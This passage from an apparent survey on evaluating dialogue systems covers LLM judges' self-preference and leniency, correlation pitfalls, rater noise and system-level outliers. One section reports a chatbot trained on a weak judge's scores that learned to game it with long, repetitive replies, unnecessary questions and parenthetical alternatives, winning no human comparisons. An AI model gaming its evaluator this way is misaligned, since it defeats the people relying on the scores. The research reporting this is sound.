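| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.93 | 4.49 | −0.56 |
| OpenChat | 3.20 | 2.83 | +0.37 |
| Gemma | 2.82 | 2.59 | +0.23 |

GPT-5-Nano gave its own sessions lower scores than GLM-5 gave them, which has been cited as evidence that it doesn't inflate its own scores. This evidence is insufficient, because a strict judge can score its own work lower than another judge would and still favour it over other models' work. Testing for this bias requires checking whether GPT-5-Nano was less strict with its own sessions than with other models'.

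The data neither establish nor rule out that GPT-5-Nano favors itself as a judge, because the result depends on which other models are used for comparison. Across all five other models, its scores averaged 0.13 points below GLM-5's, and it scored itself slightly lower than that gap would predict. Across the three other models that both judges placed in the top four, its scores were 0.42 points below GLM-5's, and it scored itself 0.18 points higher than that gap would predict. This was enough to affect the ranking, since GPT-5-Nano ranked itself first and GLM-5 ranked Phi-4 first.

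Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings is more informative. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compares GPT-4o with three trained annotators who rated the same dialogues with the same instructions. The gap between GPT-4o's scores and theirs was about as large for GPT-4o's own dialogues as for other models', which suggests that GPT-4o has little or no preference for its own text. As a simple precaution, Gosai and colleagues did not use any of the models under evaluation as judges.

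### Scores near the top of the scale

Language model judges can also be too generous, which is a separate problem from favouritism. In *EmplifAI* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash graded 100 Japanese medical dialogues that language models had written to be empathetic. Its average scores for a GPT model's dialogues were between 4.97 and 5.00 on seven qualities. Correlation can't be calculated when every dialogue gets a 5, because the scores don't vary, so the researchers reported the average difference from the human scores instead. For most of the other models, the judge's scores correlated moderately or strongly with crowdworkers' scores.

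A judge that gives nearly every dialogue a 5 can confirm that dialogues are acceptable, but it can't help a developer choose between two good systems. Ranking or pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge has to choose even when both responses are good.

### When the score becomes a training reward

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* describes using a judge's scores to train a chatbot, the small language model Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog conversations. The judge was a second copy of the same model. For each context, the chatbot wrote 16 replies, and the judge scored each one for how similar it was in meaning to the real reply and how much of the real reply's information it contained. Training then made replies with above-average scores more likely.

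The rewards rose steadily, to about 1.4 out of a possible 2, and to about 1.8 when the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying. But the replies became worse. Two annotators compared each version's replies to 100 contexts with the real ones, and the researchers also measured the average log-probability that the chatbot gave to real replies, where higher is better:

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
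|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real reply, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The chatbots trained on the judge's scores won no comparisons. They learned to write very long replies, repeat details from the conversation, ask unnecessary questions and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the chatbot learned others. Having the chatbot reason before replying made the problem worse when the reward was the judge's score, but helped when the reward was the probability of the real reply.

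The judge was weak, and the researchers had chosen it partly because its scores had a correlation above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. Claude's scores in turn had correlations above 0.5 with people's on the same two qualities. These figures don't guarantee that the small judge agreed with people at all. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in the range

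0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75

or from −0.5 to 1.

The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would probably have resisted this particular chatbot. That doesn't show that a stronger judge would be safe to use as a reward, because the chatbot had learned to exploit the small judge and was never trained against Claude. Deriu and colleagues had found the same problem with trained metrics, but here it occurred even though the judge could compare every response with the real reply.

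## Why the same metric gets different correlations in different studies

Developers usually test a new metric on data they collected themselves, so its correlation with human ratings is hard to compare with another metric's. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) ran 23 metrics on the same ten collections of rated responses, and most metrics did well on some collections and badly on others. A metric's correlation can change a great deal depending on which responses people rated, how consistently they rated them or whether the researchers averaged the scores.

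### Twenty-three metrics on ten datasets

Yeh and colleagues used the developers' own trained models where they could, and trained RUBER and two of its successors themselves on DailyDialog. Only six of the collections include reference responses, so BERTScore and the other referenced metrics have no results on the remaining four. These are some of the Spearman correlations with human ratings, for single responses except in the last row:

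| Rated responses | BERTScore | USR | GRADE | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.22 | USR, 0.42 |
| PersonaChat | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.35 | USL-H, 0.52 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.57 | GRADE, 0.57 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.30 | DEB, 0.40 |
| DailyDialog, GRADE's collection | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.25 | DEB, 0.36 |
| DailyDialog, PredictiveEngage's collection | – | 0.64 | 0.62 | USL-H, 0.70 |
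| DailyDialog, HolisticEval's collection | – | 0.65 | 0.70 | HolisticEval, 0.76 |
| Twitter (DSTC6) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 | BERTScore, 0.34 |
| Chats that include two strong chatbots (FED) | – | 0.12 | 0.12 | DynaEval, 0.32 |
| Whole chats with users (DSTC9) | – | 0.02 | −0.07 | FlowScore, 0.14 |

Eight metrics each ranked first on at least one collection. USL-H resembles USR but also checks whether a reply is a well-formed utterance, and HolisticEval relies mainly on the language model GPT-2. DynaEval and FlowScore measure how a whole conversation develops. Yeh and colleagues name USR, GRADE, DEB and USL-H as the most consistent metrics for single responses. Averaging all the metrics gave correlations of 0.47 on Topical-Chat and 0.53 on PersonaChat, higher than any single metric, but only 0.15 on GRADE's DailyDialog collection.

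BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was highest on Twitter, where it barely beat ROUGE-L (0.33) and METEOR (0.32). Simple neural networks generated those replies, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that comparison with a reference is enough to catch a reply full of irrelevant words. On GRADE's three collections, which contain replies from better chatbots, BERTScore's correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.22. Yeh and colleagues write that its language model helped it there, but it beat all the word-overlap metrics only on ConvAI2. On DailyDialog, BLEU-4 (0.18) and ROUGE-L (0.15) both had higher correlations than BERTScore (0.10).

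Most metrics did best on the data their developers had used. MAUDE, which was trained on PersonaChat, had a correlation of 0.30 on PersonaChat and on the closely related ConvAI2, but 0.08 on Topical-Chat and −0.06 on EmpatheticDialogues. HolisticEval fell from 0.76 on its own dataset to −0.12 on Topical-Chat, but this comparison exaggerates the drop because the first figure is for its coherence score alone and the second is for an average of three scores. ADEM never exceeded 0.12, and did best on Twitter, the source of its training data.

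A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on which quality people rate. USL-H was the best metric at predicting how specific a reply was in FED. HolisticEval, USR and GRADE all predicted coherence well on HolisticEval's collection but poorly on the FED conversations. The raters may have understood "coherence" differently, but nobody can check because HolisticEval's developers did not publish their exact instructions.

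USR's correlation was 0.06 on one DailyDialog collection and about 0.65 on two others. All three collections take their contexts from the same conversations, so unfamiliar text can't explain the difference.

### Mixing good and bad responses

One possible reason is the mix of responses. Suppose that people rate eight replies, four from a bad chatbot and four from a good one:

| | Human ratings | Metric scores |
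|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Good replies | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |

Within each group the correlation is 0, because replies with the higher rating get the same scores as replies with the lower rating. For all eight replies together, the averages are 3 and 1.5, the products of the deviations add up to 12, and the squared deviations add up to 20 and 10. The correlation is 12/√(20 × 10), or 0.85. The metric separates the two chatbots, but it is useless for choosing between two replies from the same chatbot.

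The pooled correlation also depends on the size of the gap between the two chatbots. If the better chatbot's replies had ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3 and metric scores of 1, 2, 1, 2, it would be only 0.50. A researcher can therefore raise a metric's correlation by including a worse chatbot.

This may partly explain the results on DailyDialog. PredictiveEngage's collection mixes human replies with those of a simple neural network, while GRADE's has replies from two stronger models. But the collections also differ in their raters and in how much of the conversation they include, so the mix of responses may not explain everything. USR did just as well on HolisticEval's collection, which contains only a simple network's replies.

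The type of chatbot can affect a metric's correlation with human ratings as much as the chatbot's quality does. Yeh and colleagues found that USR had a correlation of 0.42 on replies from retrieval systems and 0.15 on replies from generative ones. FlowScore had the opposite pattern, with −0.05 for retrieval systems and 0.22 for generative ones.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have found the same problem. *Beyond Correlation* (2024), a paper on multimedia quality, reports that Pearson and Spearman correlations change markedly when the test covers only a narrow range of quality. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) attributes most high correlations to large quality gaps between the systems tested. It recommends collecting new human ratings as systems improve, since current systems are presumably closer in quality.

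### Noisy raters

Random disagreement among raters lowers every metric's correlation. The standard formula for this, called attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that would recur if one repeated the measurement. A program that always gives the same reply the same score has a reliability of 1, while an LLM judge that samples its answers has a somewhat lower reliability.

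Two studies of the same metric could report different correlations only because one used more raters per response. Suppose the metric has a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 0.60 with human ratings. If one person rates each response, and those ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.60 × √0.5, or 0.42. If five such people rate each response, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 5 × 0.5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.83, and the observed correlation rises to 0.55.

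Even a perfect metric can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) writes this ceiling as

ceiling = √(V / (V + N/k))

where V is the variance in true quality across responses, N is the average variance among people's ratings of the same response, and k is the number of raters. If V and N are both 1, the ceiling is 0.71 with one rater and 0.91 with five. If the responses are more alike, so that V is only 0.25, the ceiling with five raters drops to 0.75. A narrow range of quality therefore makes the ratings less reliable even when the raters are just as careful.

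*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how to estimate the ceiling from ordinary ratings when some items have more raters, or more disagreement, than others. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin checked this by splitting existing ratings in half. On one set of speech clips, the predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80. In the worst case, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual one was 0.30. The method needs at least three ratings per item, so researchers can't use it on collections like ADEM's, which has one rating per response.

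The ceiling, which is the highest correlation the noise in the ratings allows, helps show whether a poor result comes from the metric or from the ratings. Cumlin tested a program that predicts speech quality. Its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.87 on all clips, where the ceiling was 0.95, and 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 and 0.56. Noisy ratings therefore explain some of the drop, but the program was also worse at judging the distorted clips.

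The correction fails when raters hardly agree. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade practice consultations between medical students and patients. Six people also graded 12 of the dialogues, with two people grading each one. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures rater agreement and is around 0 when two ratings of the same dialogue are no more alike than ratings of different dialogues.

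| Quality | Agreement between people (ICC) | Judge with people, Pearson | Judge with people, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the coherence ratings was 0.76, but if those ratings had a reliability of 0, a judge could correlate with them only by chance. The most likely explanation is that 12 dialogues are too few to measure either the correlation or the reliability precisely. Fisher's 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.33 to 0.93, and the raters' true agreement could be well above zero. The lower Spearman correlation also suggests that one or two extreme dialogues account for much of the 0.76. The result is therefore not good evidence for or against the judge.

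The same judge's checklist scores are easier to interpret. On 67 recorded consultations, they had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with the human evaluators' scores. The correlation rose to 0.82 when Bonzi and colleagues kept only the scenarios with a patient and no documents to analyse, so here too the result depended heavily on the choice of dialogues.

### Averaging over systems

Averaging each system's scores cancels much of the random noise. On the DSTC9 conversations, FlowScore's Spearman correlation was 0.14 for single conversations and 0.90 for system averages. But averaging also reduces 2,200 conversations to one point per system. Yeh and colleagues write that DSTC9 has 20 systems and DSTC6 has 11, but the results they mark as significant are consistent with the two numbers being swapped. If DSTC9 has 11, the 95% interval for the 0.90 correlation is 0.65 to 0.97, so the result is still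 impressive.

Two of GRADE's collections have only two systems each, so every system-level correlation on them is 1 or −1. ADEM got 1 on both, although its response-level correlations there were 0.07 and −0.03. GRADE got 1 on one and −1 on the other. ADEM's published system-level correlation of 0.954 comes from four systems, which is still too few. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) ranked German-to-English translation systems by human score and computed BLEU's correlation with those scores for four adjacent systems at a time. The correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four.

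A single very bad system can also produce a high correlation. If four chatbots have average human ratings of 3.0, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.2 and metric scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is 0. Adding a fifth chatbot with a rating of 1.0 and a score of 0.1 raises the Pearson correlation to 0.97 and the Spearman correlation to 0.56, even though the metric still can't tell which of the original four are better.

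Outlying systems can make a metric look better or worse than it is. Mathur and colleagues found that YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source text, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 English-to-German systems, but −0.01 when two outliers were removed. Removing the same two systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. On English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and removing that system changed YiSi-2's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

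To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measure each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by

MAD = 1.483 × the median of all these distances

They set aside any system for which the result exceeds 2.5. In the chatbot example, the median is 3.0 and the median distance is 0.2, so MAD is 0.30 and the worst chatbot's result is 2.0/0.30, or 6.7. Medians work better than the mean and standard deviation, which the outlier would distort. But removing outliers can hide a serious fault in a metric, such as giving a terrible system a high score, so it is best to report the correlation both with and without them.

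Something similar may have happened in dialogue. On the DSTC6 systems, BERT-RUBER had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 but a Spearman correlation of 0.09. One or two extreme systems could produce this gap, but Yeh and colleagues don't investigate it.

Averaging over more test sentences can't remove a metric's systematic errors. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how often metrics and people disagreed about which of two translation systems was better. Across 1,324 pairs of systems, BERTScore disagreed with people on 10.2% and BLEU on 14.1%. Wei and Jia attribute 8.6 and 12.7 percentage points of these rates, respectively, to bias, which would remain even with an unlimited number of test sentences.

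Averages of human ratings are unbiased but vary a lot. Suppose that two chatbots truly differ by 0.1 points and that single ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 independent ratings of each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.14, so the worse chatbot would get the higher average about 24% of the time. Wei and Jia found that, because of this variance, some translation metrics were more accurate than a small number of human ratings. A low system-level correlation can therefore be partly due to noise in the human averages.

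### Reliable raters who disagree with other raters

The attenuation formula deals with random disagreement, but two groups of people can each be consistent and still want different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. These are the average Pearson correlations over four qualities, with the language model Qwen2.5-32B as the judge:

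| | With the experts | With the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member of the group, with the others | 0.76 | 0.62 |

This judge would look fairly good in a study that used only the experts and worthless in one that used only the crowdworkers. A better judge would not close the gap. From the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times larger, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts' average ratings predicted those of the crowdworkers no better than the judge did.

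Correcting for noise doesn't close the gap, because the experts and the crowdworkers were both reliable. For coherence, dividing by the ceiling that reliability sets raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03. Narayanan suggests checking how much of the variation in ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article than on the system, so they were of little use for comparing systems.

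The cause is unknown. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which probably increased their agreement. The study covers only one dataset of summaries and one family of judges. Few datasets keep two groups' ratings separate, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is in dialogue. Lowe suspected a similar problem when ADEM, which was trained on crowdworkers' ratings, failed to predict computer science students' ratings.

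### Human evaluation protocols disagree too

The same kind of rater can also give different answers when the procedure changes. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five procedures using crowdworkers. They tested a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters against three alternatives: the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller model, and a model of the same size trained on Reddit but not on purpose-built conversations. This is how often the full BlenderBot came out as more human:

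| Procedure | Against no minimum length | Against smaller model | Against Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | 79% | 54% | 93% |
| Choose between two chats with people | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Choose between two chats of a model with itself | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| Rate one model's replies at each turn | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| Rate one model at the end of the chat | 59% | 66% | 73% |

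The model trained only on Reddit lost by a wide margin when people compared replies during a conversation, but almost tied when others read finished chats. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone taking part in the conversation than to someone reading it afterwards. Differences in length were clearest when people saw two models side by side.

The difference between 93% and 54% is partly due to how they were calculated. BlenderBot won more turns in 93% of conversations, leaving out the first turn. It won 81% of all individual choices, which is still far above 54%.

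These differences between rating methods affect any metric tested against the ratings. A metric that detects irrelevant replies would probably correlate better with choices made at each turn, and one that rewards length would probably correlate better with side-by-side comparisons. Smith and colleagues also found that ratings of single models depended strongly on the day they were collected, so they collected ratings for all four models at the same time.

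### Alternatives to a single correlation

Several researchers would judge a metric by whether it identifies the better of two systems, which is the decision a developer faces, instead of by system-level correlation. Mathur and colleagues count two kinds of error: accepting an improvement in the metric that people don't notice, and rejecting an improvement that they do notice. Outliers have less influence on this measure because a terrible system affects only the pairs that include it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reporting agreement on individual items alongside any comparison of systems, because a metric can rank systems well and still score many items wrongly.

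*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating the items that people agree on from those they don't. In one test, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the language model Claude 3 Sonnet did the same. Across all items, the model's agreement with the majority was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and agreement between people was 0.70, so the model looked as good as a person.

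But this compares the model with a majority vote and people with one another, and a majority vote is less noisy than a single person's rating. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model gave a different answer 11% of the time, and these are probably real mistakes. On the most disputed items, alpha was 0.37 for the model and 0.04 for the people, but this is weak evidence about the model because the majority was often slim.

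For matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing the full distribution of ratings instead of assuming a single "correct" one. They group items by median human rating and use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the judge's ratings differ from people's within each group. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If people give half 4s and half 5s and the judge gives only 4s, it is 0.31. The measure can miss errors on individual items that cancel out within a group, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to correlation.

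Plotting the ratings in these groups can also reveal faults that a single agreement score doesn't show. When Mistral Large judged the coherence of summaries, its alpha with human raters was 0.49. The plot showed that it never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) groups conversations by the score its judge gave them. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with participants' ratings of 64 emotional-support conversations. Agreement was better in the upper half of the scale, so the paper treats a ranking of two models as inconclusive if both score between 2 and 6 out of 10. This precaution is sensible, but each band contains few of the 64 conversations, and correlations within a narrow band tend to be low for any judge.
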